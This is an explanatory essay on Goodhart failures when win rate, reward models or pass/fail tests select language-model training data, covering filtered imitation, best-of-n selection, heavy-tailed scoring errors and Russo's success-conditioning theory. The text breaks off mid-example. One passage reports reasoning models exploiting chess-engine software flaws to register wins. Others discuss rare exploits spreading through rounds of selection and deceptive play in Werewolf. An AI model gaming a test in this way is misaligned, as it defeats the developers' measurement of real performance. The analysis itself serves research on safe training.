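# Goodhart failures when win rate or another proxy selects the training data

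## Selecting training data by a score, and Goodhart's law

A developer who wants a language model to reason well can have models play thousands of games and then train a new model on the winners' transcripts. Good reasoning is hard to grade, so the developer uses wins, which are easy to record, as a proxy for it.

Researchers have tried training models on winners' transcripts from Werewolf, a party game in which hidden killers try to talk their way out of suspicion. Sound reasoning helps a player win, but so may fluent lying or talking more than everyone else. The winners' transcripts will then contain more of all three, and a model that imitates them can pick up any of the three. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure that tracks something well while people only observe it tends to track it less well once they use it to make choices.

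The *target quality* is what the developer wants the model to learn, such as sound reasoning or honest persuasion. A *proxy* is a measurable score used in its place. *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth's philosophical paper on when proxies do harm, distinguishes several ways a proxy can fall short. It may cover only some of the features that matter. For example, checking only the final answer to a math problem leaves out the steps. It may also cover the right features but give them the wrong weights, or it may measure something else that only correlates with the target, as win rate does.

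The *pool* is the set of all candidate examples the developer selects from. *Selection pressure* is how strictly the developer applies the proxy. Keeping the top 1% of the pool is stronger selection than keeping the top half, and ten rounds of selecting and retraining are stronger than one. A *side trait* is an unintended property that raises the proxy and so becomes more common in the selected data. For example, fluent lying in Werewolf is a side trait if the developer's aim was honest reasoning.

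### How a score picks the data

The simplest method is to discard data that scores below a cut-off. For example, a developer might train a text classifier to tell reference works from random web pages, then use it to score every page in the pool. A language model can do the scoring too. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a reasoning model whose developers used a language model to rate general examples for helpfulness and safety, and dropped the low scorers. For reasoning examples, they checked the format and whether a program could verify the final answer. These checks are also proxies, because a correctly formatted, verifiable answer can still follow from bad reasoning.

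In *filtered imitation*, a model attempts a task many times, a test marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the developer trains the model to copy only the successes. It is also called rejection fine-tuning or filtered behaviour cloning. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, finds the same idea in the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, in robotics, and in STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on those of its own explanations that end in the right answer.

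In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to each prompt, a scorer rates them, and only the top answer enters the training set. The scorer is often a *reward model*, a model trained on preference data to score outputs. For mathematics problems, it can be a program that checks the result. Selection pressure grows with n because the developer keeps only one answer in n.

Preference pairs rely on a *judge*, a person or model that picks the better of two answers. The developer can train on the preferred answers alone, or use a method that makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so. A single comparison selects only mildly, because it keeps half the answers. The selection pressure builds if the developer repeats the cycle with new answers from the updated model.

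### Why filtering counts as optimisation

Selecting training data by a score optimises that score, even when the training step is only imitation, in which the model learns to predict the selected text. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), a paper on training language models by reward, shows this by rewriting the objective. Deleting the failures and imitating the rest is the same as training on every attempt weighted by its reward, with failures given a weight of zero.

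A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a model solves problems by habit A half the time and by habit B the other half, and the test passes 60% of the A attempts and 40% of the B attempts. Of all the passes, 60% come from habit A. A model that imitates the passes perfectly will therefore use A 60% of the time, and its pass rate will rise from 50% to 52%. In general, let π(a) be the probability that the model takes action a, Q(a) the success rate after that action, and V the average success rate. Then the new probability is

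π′(a) = π(a) × Q(a) / V.

The factors multiply over repeated rounds, so habit A's share reaches 88% after five rounds and 98% after ten. This happens even though A appears nowhere in the training code and the model never receives the test score as a number.

Russo proves that perfect imitation of successes exactly solves a constrained optimisation problem, which is to raise the success rate as far as possible, to a first approximation, without moving more than a certain distance from the old behaviour. The distance is measured by the χ² divergence, which describes how far apart two probability distributions lie. The data determine the limit through how much success rates vary from action to action, measured by dividing their standard deviation by their mean and squaring the result. In a one-step problem like the example above, the relative gain, the distance moved and this measure of variation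 are equal, and for habits A and B each is 4%.

A round of selection changes little when the actions have similar success rates. In Russo's example, two options have success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, and one round raises the overall rate from 50% to 50.005%. By the formula above, the better option would need about 110 rounds to reach a share of 90%.

Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that, for a broad class of decision problems and with exact updates, repeatedly training a model to imitate its successes converges to the best-scoring policy among those that use only actions the starting model had some chance of taking. Actions with probability zero stay at zero. The theorem concerns only the score, so the developer gets habit A whether A is careful deduction or a trick that fools the test. Russo's guarantee that exact imitation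 of successes never lowers the success rate has the same gap, since it concerns success as the test defines it. Russo warns that a developer who turns a graded reward into pass or fail may speed up improvement but risks drifting from the true objective.

### Win rate

In games, *win rate* is the share of games a player wins. In judged comparisons, two models answer the same prompts and a judge picks the better answer to each. A model's win rate is then the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its answer, with ties usually counted as half a win. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard compute it against one fixed opponent.

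A model's win rate depends on the opponents, the judge and the tasks as well as on the model itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock wins every game against an opponent who always plays scissors and none against one who always plays paper. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a milder version of this when they had GPT-4-Turbo compare the answers of three models at a time. On 4% to 8% of the instructions, depending on the trio, its verdicts were inconsistent, for example A over B, B over C, and C over A. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge, the figure was 21% to 23%. Averaging over all instructions removed the cycles, but the ranking of the models still changed with the choice of opponent.

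Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, measured the size of the shift. They compared 22 models with one another on 750 prompts and used the ranking from all pairs as their *gold measure*. A gold measure takes more work than a proxy but is closer to what one wants to know, so it can be used to check the proxy. They then ranked the models again by win rate against a single opponent. With the mid-ranking Gemma 3 27B as the opponent, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.96, where 1 means the same order. With o3, the strongest model in the set, the correlation was 0.82, because o3 beat all the other models on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and a prompt on which they all lose gives no information about which of them is better. Overall, the choice of opponent mattered about as much as the choice of judge. It probably also matters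 when wins select training data. Against very weak opponents, nearly every transcript passes, so the filter does little to separate better transcripts from worse ones.

The mix of tasks affects win rate just as directly. A model that wins 70% of coding prompts and 40% of writing prompts has a win rate of 55% on an even mix, and 64% if 80% of the prompts are about coding. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) shows that ratings from user-submitted prompts are sensitive to this kind of redundancy, whether accidental or deliberate.

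The ratings they examined are based on *Elo ratings*, which come from chess and summarize each player's results against many opponents in one number. A player with a 100-point lead has a predicted 64% chance of winning, and a player with a 400-point lead has about a 91% chance. A rating still depends on the circumstances in which it was measured. *When Elo Lies* (2026) studied language models on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces and found that the same model's rating could change drastically with the order of its submissions, the difficulty of the contests and chance differences between runs.

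### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, coined the law half in jest. In the early 1970s, the estimated relationship between the money supply and the rest of the economy broke down in many developed countries, and the breakdown was almost always worst for the measure of money that the central bank had adopted as its guide. In a 1975 paper, which the Reserve Bank of Australia lists as the first reference to the law, Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once "pressure is placed upon ...". Most people quote the version by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

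Both wordings are about the measure. Neither implies that the outcome must get worse, and Neth gives an example of why it need not. Suppose that happiness and beauty matter equally, resources are limited, and the proxy measures only happiness. Maximising the proxy produces about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Someone who started with 3 units of each falls from a total of 6 to 4.25, while someone who started with 2 of each gains slightly, from 4 to 4.25. Whether a proxy does harm depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected good can fall.

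The wordings also don't specify how the collapse happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Their basic model closely fits data selection. In it, a "regulator" cannot observe the true goal, so it admits only states whose proxy score exceeds a threshold.

*Regressional* failure occurs because the proxy equals the target quality plus random error, so the highest-scoring answers tend to have both high quality and errors in their favor. A developer who keeps the answers that a reward model scores highest gets better answers than average, but not as good as the scores suggest. If quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, then on average half of a top answer's lead over the average score comes from error. Stricter selection still improves quality in this case. Manheim and Garrabrant regard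 this failure as unavoidable for any inexact proxy.

*Extremal* failure occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relationship between the proxy and quality no longer holds. The proxy may have been a simplification that fitted only the ordinary range, or different rules may apply at the extreme. Suppose that formal vocabulary correlates with quality among ordinary web pages, and that a classifier scores pages accordingly. Keeping the top 10% may yield well-edited articles, while keeping the top 0.01% yields pages of empty jargon, which were almost absent from the classifier's own training data. Unlike in the regressional case, stricter selection can make the data worse.

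*Causal* failure requires someone to intervene. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who drills pupils in test-taking, after which scores on two tests no longer correlate as they did. In data selection, suppose careful players tend both to win and to argue in numbered steps. A developer notices this, tells every player to number their steps, and selects transcripts with numbered steps, but careless players now number their steps too. Retraining could have the same effect without the instruction, because a model that has learned to number its steps will do so throughout the next pool of transcripts, whether or not it argues carefully.

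*Adversarial* failure involves another agent with its own goals. The agent may anticipate the filter. For example, a publisher who wants advertising revenue and knows which pages developers favour can disguise advertisements as reference articles. The developer may also create the problem by rewarding the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 behaved when told to beat a chess engine. Once they inferred that the engine was too strong to beat by legal play, they often exploited flaws in the software to register a win. A developer who selected those transcripts by result would be training on the exploits.

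Only the adversarial variant needs an agent that games the measure. Regressional and extremal failures need only selection pressure, so they can occur even in a pool of old web pages whose authors knew nothing about language models. A causal failure needs an intervention, but a well-intentioned developer can supply it. Keeping the score secret may therefore hinder the publisher with the disguised advertisements, but it does not reduce noise in a reward model.

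The distinction also affects how to interpret a model that has learned many tricks for beating the test after ten rounds of filtered imitation. Selection alone can produce such a model, even though it may look as if the model set out to beat the test. Manheim and Garrabrant count evolution as a form of selection pressure, since each generation descends from the survivors of the last and no organism has to aim at anything. The chess models, by contrast, turned to the exploit after working out that they would otherwise lose.

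## What selection on an imperfect score does to other traits

Selecting on a score shifts every trait that correlates with it, wanted or not. When the score and the trait are normally distributed, a short formula gives the size of the shift.

Put both on a standard scale, so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in the pool, and let r be the correlation between them. An item's trait then equals r times its score, plus a remainder that has nothing to do with the score. Across the selected items the remainder averages zero, so the mean of the trait in the selected set is

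r × i.

Here i is the *selection intensity*, the mean score of the selected items. It equals the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off divided by the fraction the developer keeps, so it depends only on that fraction. It is 0.80 for the top half of the pool, 1.755 for the top tenth, 2.665 for the top hundredth and 3.367 for the top thousandth. Animal breeders call the change in a trait they did not select for the *correlated response*, though they measure it in the offspring, as in the laying-hen experiments described later.

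Suppose a reward model's scores correlate 0.5 with the quality of answers and 0.4 with their length. The top tenth of answers by score then average 0.5 × 1.755 = 0.88 standard deviations above the pool in quality and 0.70 in length. For the top thousandth, the gains are 1.68 in quality and 1.35 in length. The gain in length is 0.8 times the gain in quality at any cut-off, so the developer can improve the ratio only by changing the score. The correlation between quality and length does not enter the formula, so if scores correlate with length, selection makes answers longer even when long answers in the pool are no better than short ones.

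### When a side trait does harm

If the harm from a side trait is proportional to the trait, a stricter cut-off still cannot turn a gain into a loss. The benefit and the harm are both multiples of i, so stricter selection only enlarges the existing net gain or loss. If the harm grows faster than the trait, stricter selection can turn a gain into a loss.

Length plausibly works like this. An answer slightly longer than average loses little, while one that goes on for pages loses a lot, and so does one that is far too short. Let the average length be the right one, and let harm equal the square of the distance from it, in the same units as quality. The mean square of a standardised trait is 1 in the pool and 1 + r²ix in the selected set, where x is the cut-off in standard deviations. Selection therefore adds 0.16ix of harm, and the net gain is

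0.5i − 0.16ix.

| Share kept | Cut-off x | Intensity i | Quality gained | Length gained | Harm added | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Top tenth | 1.28 | 1.755 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.36 | +0.52 |
| Top hundredth | 2.33 | 2.665 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.99 | +0.34 |
| Top thousandth | 3.09 | 3.367 | 1.68 | 1.35 | 1.66 | +0.02 |

Keeping the top half adds no harm because it removes as many answers that are too short as it keeps answers that are too long. As selection tightens further, quality grows in proportion to i, but harm grows in proportion to i times x, and x also rises. Keeping about the top 13% works best here. Keeping only the top 0.01% gives a net loss of 0.38, even though those answers have the highest quality ignoring length.

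The fall can happen without a broken score. The correlations are the same at every cut-off, and the reward model makes no special mistakes about extreme answers, but a difference in length that hardly mattered in the middle of the pool matters a great deal at the edge. This is a case of what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal failure.

How soon the net gain falls depends on the numbers, which are invented here. If the same squared length did a tenth as much harm, the net gain would not reach zero until the cut-off was about 31 standard deviations above the mean, and no pool contains examples that far out.

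### Noise alone

If there is no side trait and the score is quality plus random normal error, the mean quality of the selected set is still r × i. Tightening the cut-off therefore always raises mean quality, but by less each time. With a correlation of 0.5, going from the top tenth to the top hundredth adds 0.46 standard deviations of quality. The next two tenfold cuts add 0.35 and 0.30, though each discards 90% of the remaining data.

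Real reward models can behave much like this. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold measure and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons between answers. They then optimised against the small models and measured the gain on the large one. The gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, or as the square root of how far the optimised model was allowed to move from its starting behaviour, whichever was smaller. Their formula fitted the results closely (R² of 97% to 99%), and they liken the process to choosing among independent normal variables using noisy comparisons.

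The square root of a logarithm grows very slowly, so if the formula is taken literally, doubling the gain from 100 comparisons would take 100 million comparisons. The formula also implies that optimising harder stops helping once all the information in the preference data has been used, and Aouad and colleagues warn that going further risks over-optimising. However, the gold measure was itself a reward model, so it would not have detected a flaw that the large and small models shared.

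### Heavy-tailed errors

In the normal model, the correlation between score and quality settles how much selection helps. With other kinds of error it does not.

Suppose the score equals quality exactly for 99% of answers. The other 1%, which are no better or worse on average, trigger a fault that adds 10 standard deviations of quality to their scores. The score still correlates 0.71 with quality. Keeping the top half raises mean quality by 0.79 standard deviations, and keeping the top tenth raises it by 1.62. Both gains exceed the 0.57 and 1.24 that the normal model predicts for the same correlation, so a developer who checked the scorer only at the top tenth would think it unusually good. But the top hundredth consists of the answers that triggered the fault, and their mean quality is no higher than the pool's, whereas the normal model predicts a gain of 1.89.

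El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyze the general case. They model the score as the target quality plus an independent error, and examine the correlation between score and quality among only the top-scoring items. They call it the *weak* form of Goodhart's law when this correlation shrinks to zero as selection tightens, which makes further selection useless, and the *strong* form when the correlation turns negative, which makes further selection harmful.

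Which form appears depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly large errors become rare. With normal errors, an error of 6 standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of 3, so very high scores tend to come from items that combine high quality with an error in their favor. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between score and quality among the top items falls to zero extremely slowly, and quality keeps rising. If errors are exponential and quality has a maximum, quality rises and then levels off.

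Power-law errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning their probability falls more slowly than any exponential. In one of the paper's examples, doubling the size of a large error makes it only about six times rarer, however large it already is. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to items of ordinary quality with very large errors. As selection becomes stricter, mean quality in the selected set rises and then falls back to the pool's mean. This happens in the example even though the score correlates 0.99999 with quality across the whole pool.

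El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rough rule from such cases. With a correlation of 0.9, keeping less than about half the pool may already be counterproductive. With 0.99, the limit is about 14%, and keeping the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal model, by contrast, a correlation of 0.5 is enough for selection to help at any cut-off.

Heavy-tailed errors do less damage if quality is heavy-tailed too. If quality has the heavier tail, the score is an excellent guide to quality among the top items. An error with the heavier tail eventually makes the score unreliable, but in one example this starts only when selecting about the best item in four million.

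To show how such errors might arise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommender system whose users' tastes drift toward whatever they have already watched. The score used to rank candidate algorithms underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 candidates, the score correlates 0.8 with the true benefit to the user, but the top-scoring candidate has a true benefit of only 986, compared with 56,539 for the best one. The simulation is deliberately simple, and they do not offer it as evidence about real systems.

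*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves similar results for keeping every item that scores above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and sufficiently heavier-tailed, the mean quality of the kept items returns to the pool's mean as the threshold rises. If the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, mean quality grows without limit. The paper also covers reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to raise a reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. If the error is heavy-tailed, the model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no penalty and no gain in quality.

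Best-of-n selection is less exposed to that failure. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the score can grow only as a power of the logarithm of n. Even with this limit, quality can fall back toward the pool's mean.

These results describe the limit of ever-stricter selection, which a developer may never get near. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) simulated best-of-n selection up to n = 512 with errors drawn from Student's t distributions, whose tails range from very heavy to nearly normal. Quality peaked and then fell within that range when the tails were heavier. It was still rising at n = 512 with the lightest tails, although the theory guarantees an eventual fall. They also prove that the outcome of best-of-n selection depends mostly on the top 1/n of the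 pool, so a scorer that passes a check at n = 32 may still fail at n = 1,000.

### Errors that depend on quality

Most of these theorems assume that the error is independent of quality, which is doubtful for any real scorer. A judge may overrate confident wrong answers more than careful right ones. Without independence, even normally distributed errors can cap or undo the gains in quality from selection.

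Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution and the scorer is perfect except on middling answers, those within one standard deviation of the mean. On those it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but extreme scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, because quality that high is much rarer than errors that large. The paper says that as the score cutoff rises, the mean quality of the selected answers approaches the pool's mean. It actually approaches one standard deviation above that, because the best of the middling answers need the smallest errors to reach the cutoff. Either way the gain is capped, whereas with independent normal errors it would grow without limit.

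Gui and colleagues show that when quality is bounded and the scoring errors are normal with a spread that depends on quality, stricter selection converges on the level of quality where the errors spread most. If that level is bad answers, strict selection does worse than picking at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which quality has no lower limit and worse items have heavier-tailed errors. As selection gets stricter, mean quality in the selected set falls without bound, even though the errors have the same mean and variance at every level of quality.

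*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), the main later reply to El-Mhamdi and Hoang, drops the independence assumption in two cases. In the first, quality and error are jointly normal. As long as quality varies more than error, selection keeps raising quality, whatever the correlation between the two. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* because the score stops distinguishing the top items but does no damage. This is the r × i result again, since their condition guarantees a positive correlation between score and quality.

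In the second case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where quality is lowest. Selection drives quality down to its minimum, and does so faster when the tail is lighter. So heavier tails are not always worse, and how error and quality are related can matter as much as how heavy the tail is.

The 2025 paper also reserves "strong" for cases in which quality falls to its minimum. It classes a return to the pool's mean as weak, whereas the 2024 paper counted that as strong if quality had first risen above the mean. The difference is large in practice, since a return to the mean wastes the effort of selection, while a fall to the minimum leaves a developer with the worst data in the pool.

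Evidence about real reward models is mixed. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from two open models looked roughly normal, one based on Pythia 1.4B when scoring random text and Starling 7B when scoring text written by a language model. Starling's scores on random text were harder to interpret. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their estimates stayed stable as the cut-off for the tail moved. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed. Earlier experiments had found that true quality falls under strong optimisation against small reward models, which would not happen if the errors were light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think dependence between error and quality is the likely explanation.

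Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 answers to each prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top eighth of answers by score were correct more often than the average answer. All six exceptions were in code generation. With a Starling 7B reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 16.5 percentage points. Scores from this family of reward models were a poor guide to code from the start, even though their light tails had made them look harmless. The spread of scores in the tail did not help predict which combinations would fail, because that requires knowing which of the top-scoring answers are correct.

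### How often the true reward falls in simulation

A fall can also come from limits on what is possible, even when the score has no random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens in small simulated environments: grids to cross, grids with a cliff edge, branching trees, and networks of states with random transitions. These are small enough for a computer to find near-optimal behaviour, and the true reward is known exactly.

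For each environment, the researchers drew a true reward at random and a second, unrelated reward. They blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. They then optimised each proxy with increasing pressure and recorded the true reward at each level, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible behaviour to 1 for the best. Their measure, the *normalised drop height*, is the highest true reward at any pressure minus the true reward at full pressure.

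The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the experiments, which yielded 30,400 data points, and ended at its peak in the rest. The percentage depends on the mix of environments and proxies, and nobody knows how closely that mix resembles the proxies developers use. Still, the result shows that a drop is common enough to worry about even when the proxy has no exploitable bug, and that an imperfect proxy often doesn't cause one.

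The explanation is geometric. If each way of behaving is described by how often it takes each action in each situation, all the possible behaviours form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases in a particular direction. Starting from inside the solid, moving in the proxy's direction also raises the true reward if the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. Eventually the path reaches a face and can only continue along it. Moving along the face to raise the proxy further may lower the true reward. Neth's example of happiness and beauty works in a similar way.

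A developer who knows the largest possible angle between the two rewards can calculate a safe point to stop. Karwowski and colleagues found that stopping there prevented every drop in true reward. But because the method guards against the worst true reward compatible with that angle, it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

### Is strong failure the default?

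*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that strong failure is "a plausible default" for general-purpose AI under continued optimisation, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on how far they optimise. Strong failure, as in the 2024 paper, means that past some point, more optimisation makes results on the true goal worse. The argument holds only if there is a gap between what developers intend and what the training objective rewards, that gap has a thick tail compared with the goal, and the breaking point is impossible to locate in advance.

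A proxy score differs from what a developer wants because human preferences are vague and depend on context, training data are finite, and no formal objective captures everything. This difference alone does not make selection harmful. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. It gives every item the wrong score but ranks them all correctly, so selecting on it does no harm.

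The argument therefore depends on the discrepancy having a thick tail. *Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that an AI system's objective leaves many aspects of behaviour unconstrained, and that the discrepancy can grow along any of them. This is plausible, but the paper measures no tails. It also overstates what is needed to avoid strong failure, which it says is a discrepancy with a thinner tail than the goal's. Gui and colleagues prove that when quality has a maximum, and so no tail, selection with independent normal errors still pushes quality toward that maximum. Exponential errors produce only a plateau. The condition for strong failure, thick tails in the relevant sense or errors concentrated on bad outcomes, is therefore narrower than *Take Goodhart Seriously* suggests.

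There is a stronger case that the breaking point cannot be found in advance. Nobody can write down the true goal of a general-purpose assistant, and even for checkable tasks, a finite sample cannot rule out a fault in a part of the tail too rare for the sample to include. But if the tails are unknowable, there is no basis for saying that they are usually thick. They are also partly knowable, because a developer can have someone check the top-scoring items against a gold measure, at least as far into the tail as the pool reaches.

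The paper shows that strong failure is possible and hard to rule out, but not that it is the default. Its practical advice still holds fairly well on this weaker claim. A developer who cannot tell where the peak lies has a reason to stop short of the strictest selection the budget allows. In the normal model, the last tenfold cut also brings little gain, which is another reason to stop earlier.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a more formal case for pessimism in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a highly capable agent chooses the behaviour whose outcomes score best on a fixed proxy. They prove that the result will be worse than acting with no information at all, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what the designer wants. The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome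 is good reveals nothing about a very similar one. They acknowledge this limitation, extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that share a value, and argue that the information needed would still be impractically large.

They also prove that, however little information the designer can convey, some proxy with a limited amount of optimisation gives a better result than no information. The catastrophe they describe depends on an agent that can reach outcomes far outside ordinary experience. A single round of data selection cannot reach such outcomes because it returns only what the pool already contains, but repeated rounds of imitation change the pool.

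## What a model learns by imitating winners

Bayes' rule gives the exact effect of one round of filtered imitation, provided that the model imitates the successes perfectly.

Researchers call the situation a model faces a *state*. In a board game the state is the position, and for a language model it is the text so far. The model then takes an action, such as playing a piece or choosing the next word. Its *policy* is the probability with which it takes each action in each state. A model that imitates successful attempts perfectly ends up with the *success-conditioned policy*, which Russo defines as

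π₊(a | s) = P(the model takes action a in state s, given that the attempt succeeds).

As before, π is the old probability of an action, Q the success rate after it and V the average success rate, all now measured from state s. A fraction π(a | s) × Q(s, a) of the attempts both take the action and succeed. Dividing by the fraction that succeed at all gives

π₊(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) / V(s).

This is the same formula as for habits A and B, applied at every step of an attempt. An action's share grows whenever it leads to success more often than the average for that state.

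### Why the measured success rate cannot fall

In a task with a single step, the new success rate is the average of Q under the new probabilities, which equals the old average of Q² divided by V. The average of a squared quantity is its squared average plus its variance, so the new success rate is

V + Var(Q) / V.

Variance is never negative, so imitating winners never lowers the success rate, and it raises the rate whenever some actions work better than others. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) uses this argument for the same update, under an older name, and extends it to tasks with many steps.

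Dividing the gain by the old success rate gives Var(Q) / V², the measure of variation introduced earlier, which Russo calls the *action-influence*. At every state of a longer task, it also equals both the relative gain and the distance the policy moves. The gain here is the improvement from choosing one action with the new policy and then continuing with the old one. The model's actual success rate from that state rises by at least as much, because its later choices improve too.

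Russo's earlier example, with success rates of 49.5% and 50.5%, is a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot machines. Its action-influence is 0.005² / 0.5², or 0.0001. A win is almost no evidence of which arm the model pulled, so one round closes only 1% of the gap to always pulling the better arm.

The equality also lets developers estimate roughly how much the measured success rate has improved without running new attempts. They can compare the probabilities that the old and new models assign to successful attempts they already have. This comparison doesn't show whether the target quality has improved, since a policy can move just as far toward a side trait.

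Imitating successes spreads rare actions slowly. No success rate exceeds 100%, so one round can multiply an action's share by at most 1/V, where V is the model's overall success rate. If a model's ordinary attempts succeed half the time, and one attempt in a million uses an exploit that always succeeds, the ratio of exploits to ordinary attempts doubles each round. The exploit accounts for about 0.1% of attempts after ten rounds and about half after twenty. Seeing no cheating in the first ten rounds is therefore weak evidence that there will be none by the twentieth.

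The method also learns nothing from failures. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* compared training on successes alone with training that also makes failures less probable, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Training on successes alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy. The paper attributes this to the training objective, which keeps the model closer to its old behaviour when failures are left out.

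### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee assumes exact imitation, which real training only approximates. For text generation, Russo shows that a trained model's success rate differs from a perfect imitator's by at most √(Δ/2), where Δ is the trained model's excess prediction loss over a whole attempt, in natural-log units. An excess of 0.02 allows a difference of up to 10 percentage points, which is larger than the gain from many rounds of selection.

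It also assumes that every attempt was aimed at the goal the developer judges it by. Some methods instead reuse a failed attempt as a success at whatever it did achieve. Suppose a robot can choose between two throws. The left throw lands on the left 60% of the time and on the right 40% of the time, and the right throw does the reverse. When its goal is the left, the robot uses the left throw 90% of the time and succeeds in 58% of attempts. When its goal is the right, it uses the right throw just as often and has the same success rate.

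A developer now pools equal numbers of both kinds of attempt and trains the robot to reach the left by copying every throw that landed there, whatever its goal was. Left throws make up half of the pool but 60% of the throws that landed on the left. The retrained robot therefore uses the left throw only 60% of the time when its goal is the left, and its success rate drops to 52%. If the robot had copied only throws whose goal was the left and that landed there, its use of the left throw for that goal would have risen to 93%.

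Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, trace such losses to this averaging across goals. In their example, one round reduces the reward by about 13%, and they prove that in some cases every further round makes the policy worse. Averaging does harm when different goals lead through similar states but require different actions. If the goals require similar actions, pooling can help by giving the model more data.

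### Turning a graded score into pass or fail

Many scores are graded rather than pass/fail. Russo shows that imitation still never lowers the average score if the developer keeps each attempt with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attempt that scores 0.7 then has a 70% chance of entering the training set. Developers more often keep every attempt that scores above a threshold, which replaces the average score with a proxy, the share of attempts that clear the threshold.

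Russo gives an exact formula for what this does to the improvement on the original score at any state:

gain with the threshold / gain with the faithful method = (ratio of the spreads) × (correlation).

The spread is the standard deviation of an action's success rate divided by its mean, so it is the square root of the action-influence. The ratio is the spread under the threshold divided by the spread under the faithful method. The correlation is between actions' performance on the threshold test and on the original score, and it plays much the same role as in the correlated response of the previous section. If the threshold doubles the spread and the correlation is 0.6, the developer gains 1.2 times as much as with the faithful method. If the correlation is negative, the average score falls, and a larger spread makes it fall further.

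In Russo's illustration, a model chooses among 100 options that give rewards between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them give 0.5 on average, but their rewards cluster near 0 and 1. The other option reliably gives about 0.9. The model starts by choosing at random, which gives an average reward of 0.504. Russo's reward distributions imply the following results after one round.

| Selection rule | Reliable option passes | Other options pass, on average | New share of reliable option | New average payment |
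|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep with probability equal to payment | 90% | 50% | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Keep payments above 0.8 | 92% | 30% | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Keep payments above 0.99 | 1.5% | 7% | 0.2% | 0.501 |

A threshold of 0.8 more than doubles the gain because the reliable option nearly always clears it and the others mostly don't. At 0.99 the volatile options pass more often than the reliable one, so the model moves away from the best option and its average payment falls below where it started. The payments are the same at both thresholds, but the stricter one selects for volatility, which is a side trait here.

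### Selection for luck

In an environment with chance events, some players choose badly and win by luck. A model trained to imitate winners can copy these players' bad choices but can't reproduce the luck thataided them.

Luck alone does not break Russo's guarantee. If one action wins 30% of games and another wins 50%, then with enough games the first loses share to the second, however lucky its individual wins were, because the formula depends on each action's overall win rate. Luck does harm when the selection rule favours a rare, very good result over a dependable, fairly good one.

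*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple case. One action returns 100 with 1% probability and nothing otherwise, so it averages 1. The other always returns 10. Suppose the pool holds 500 attempts at each action, and five attempts at the first return 100. The average return across the pool is then 5.5.

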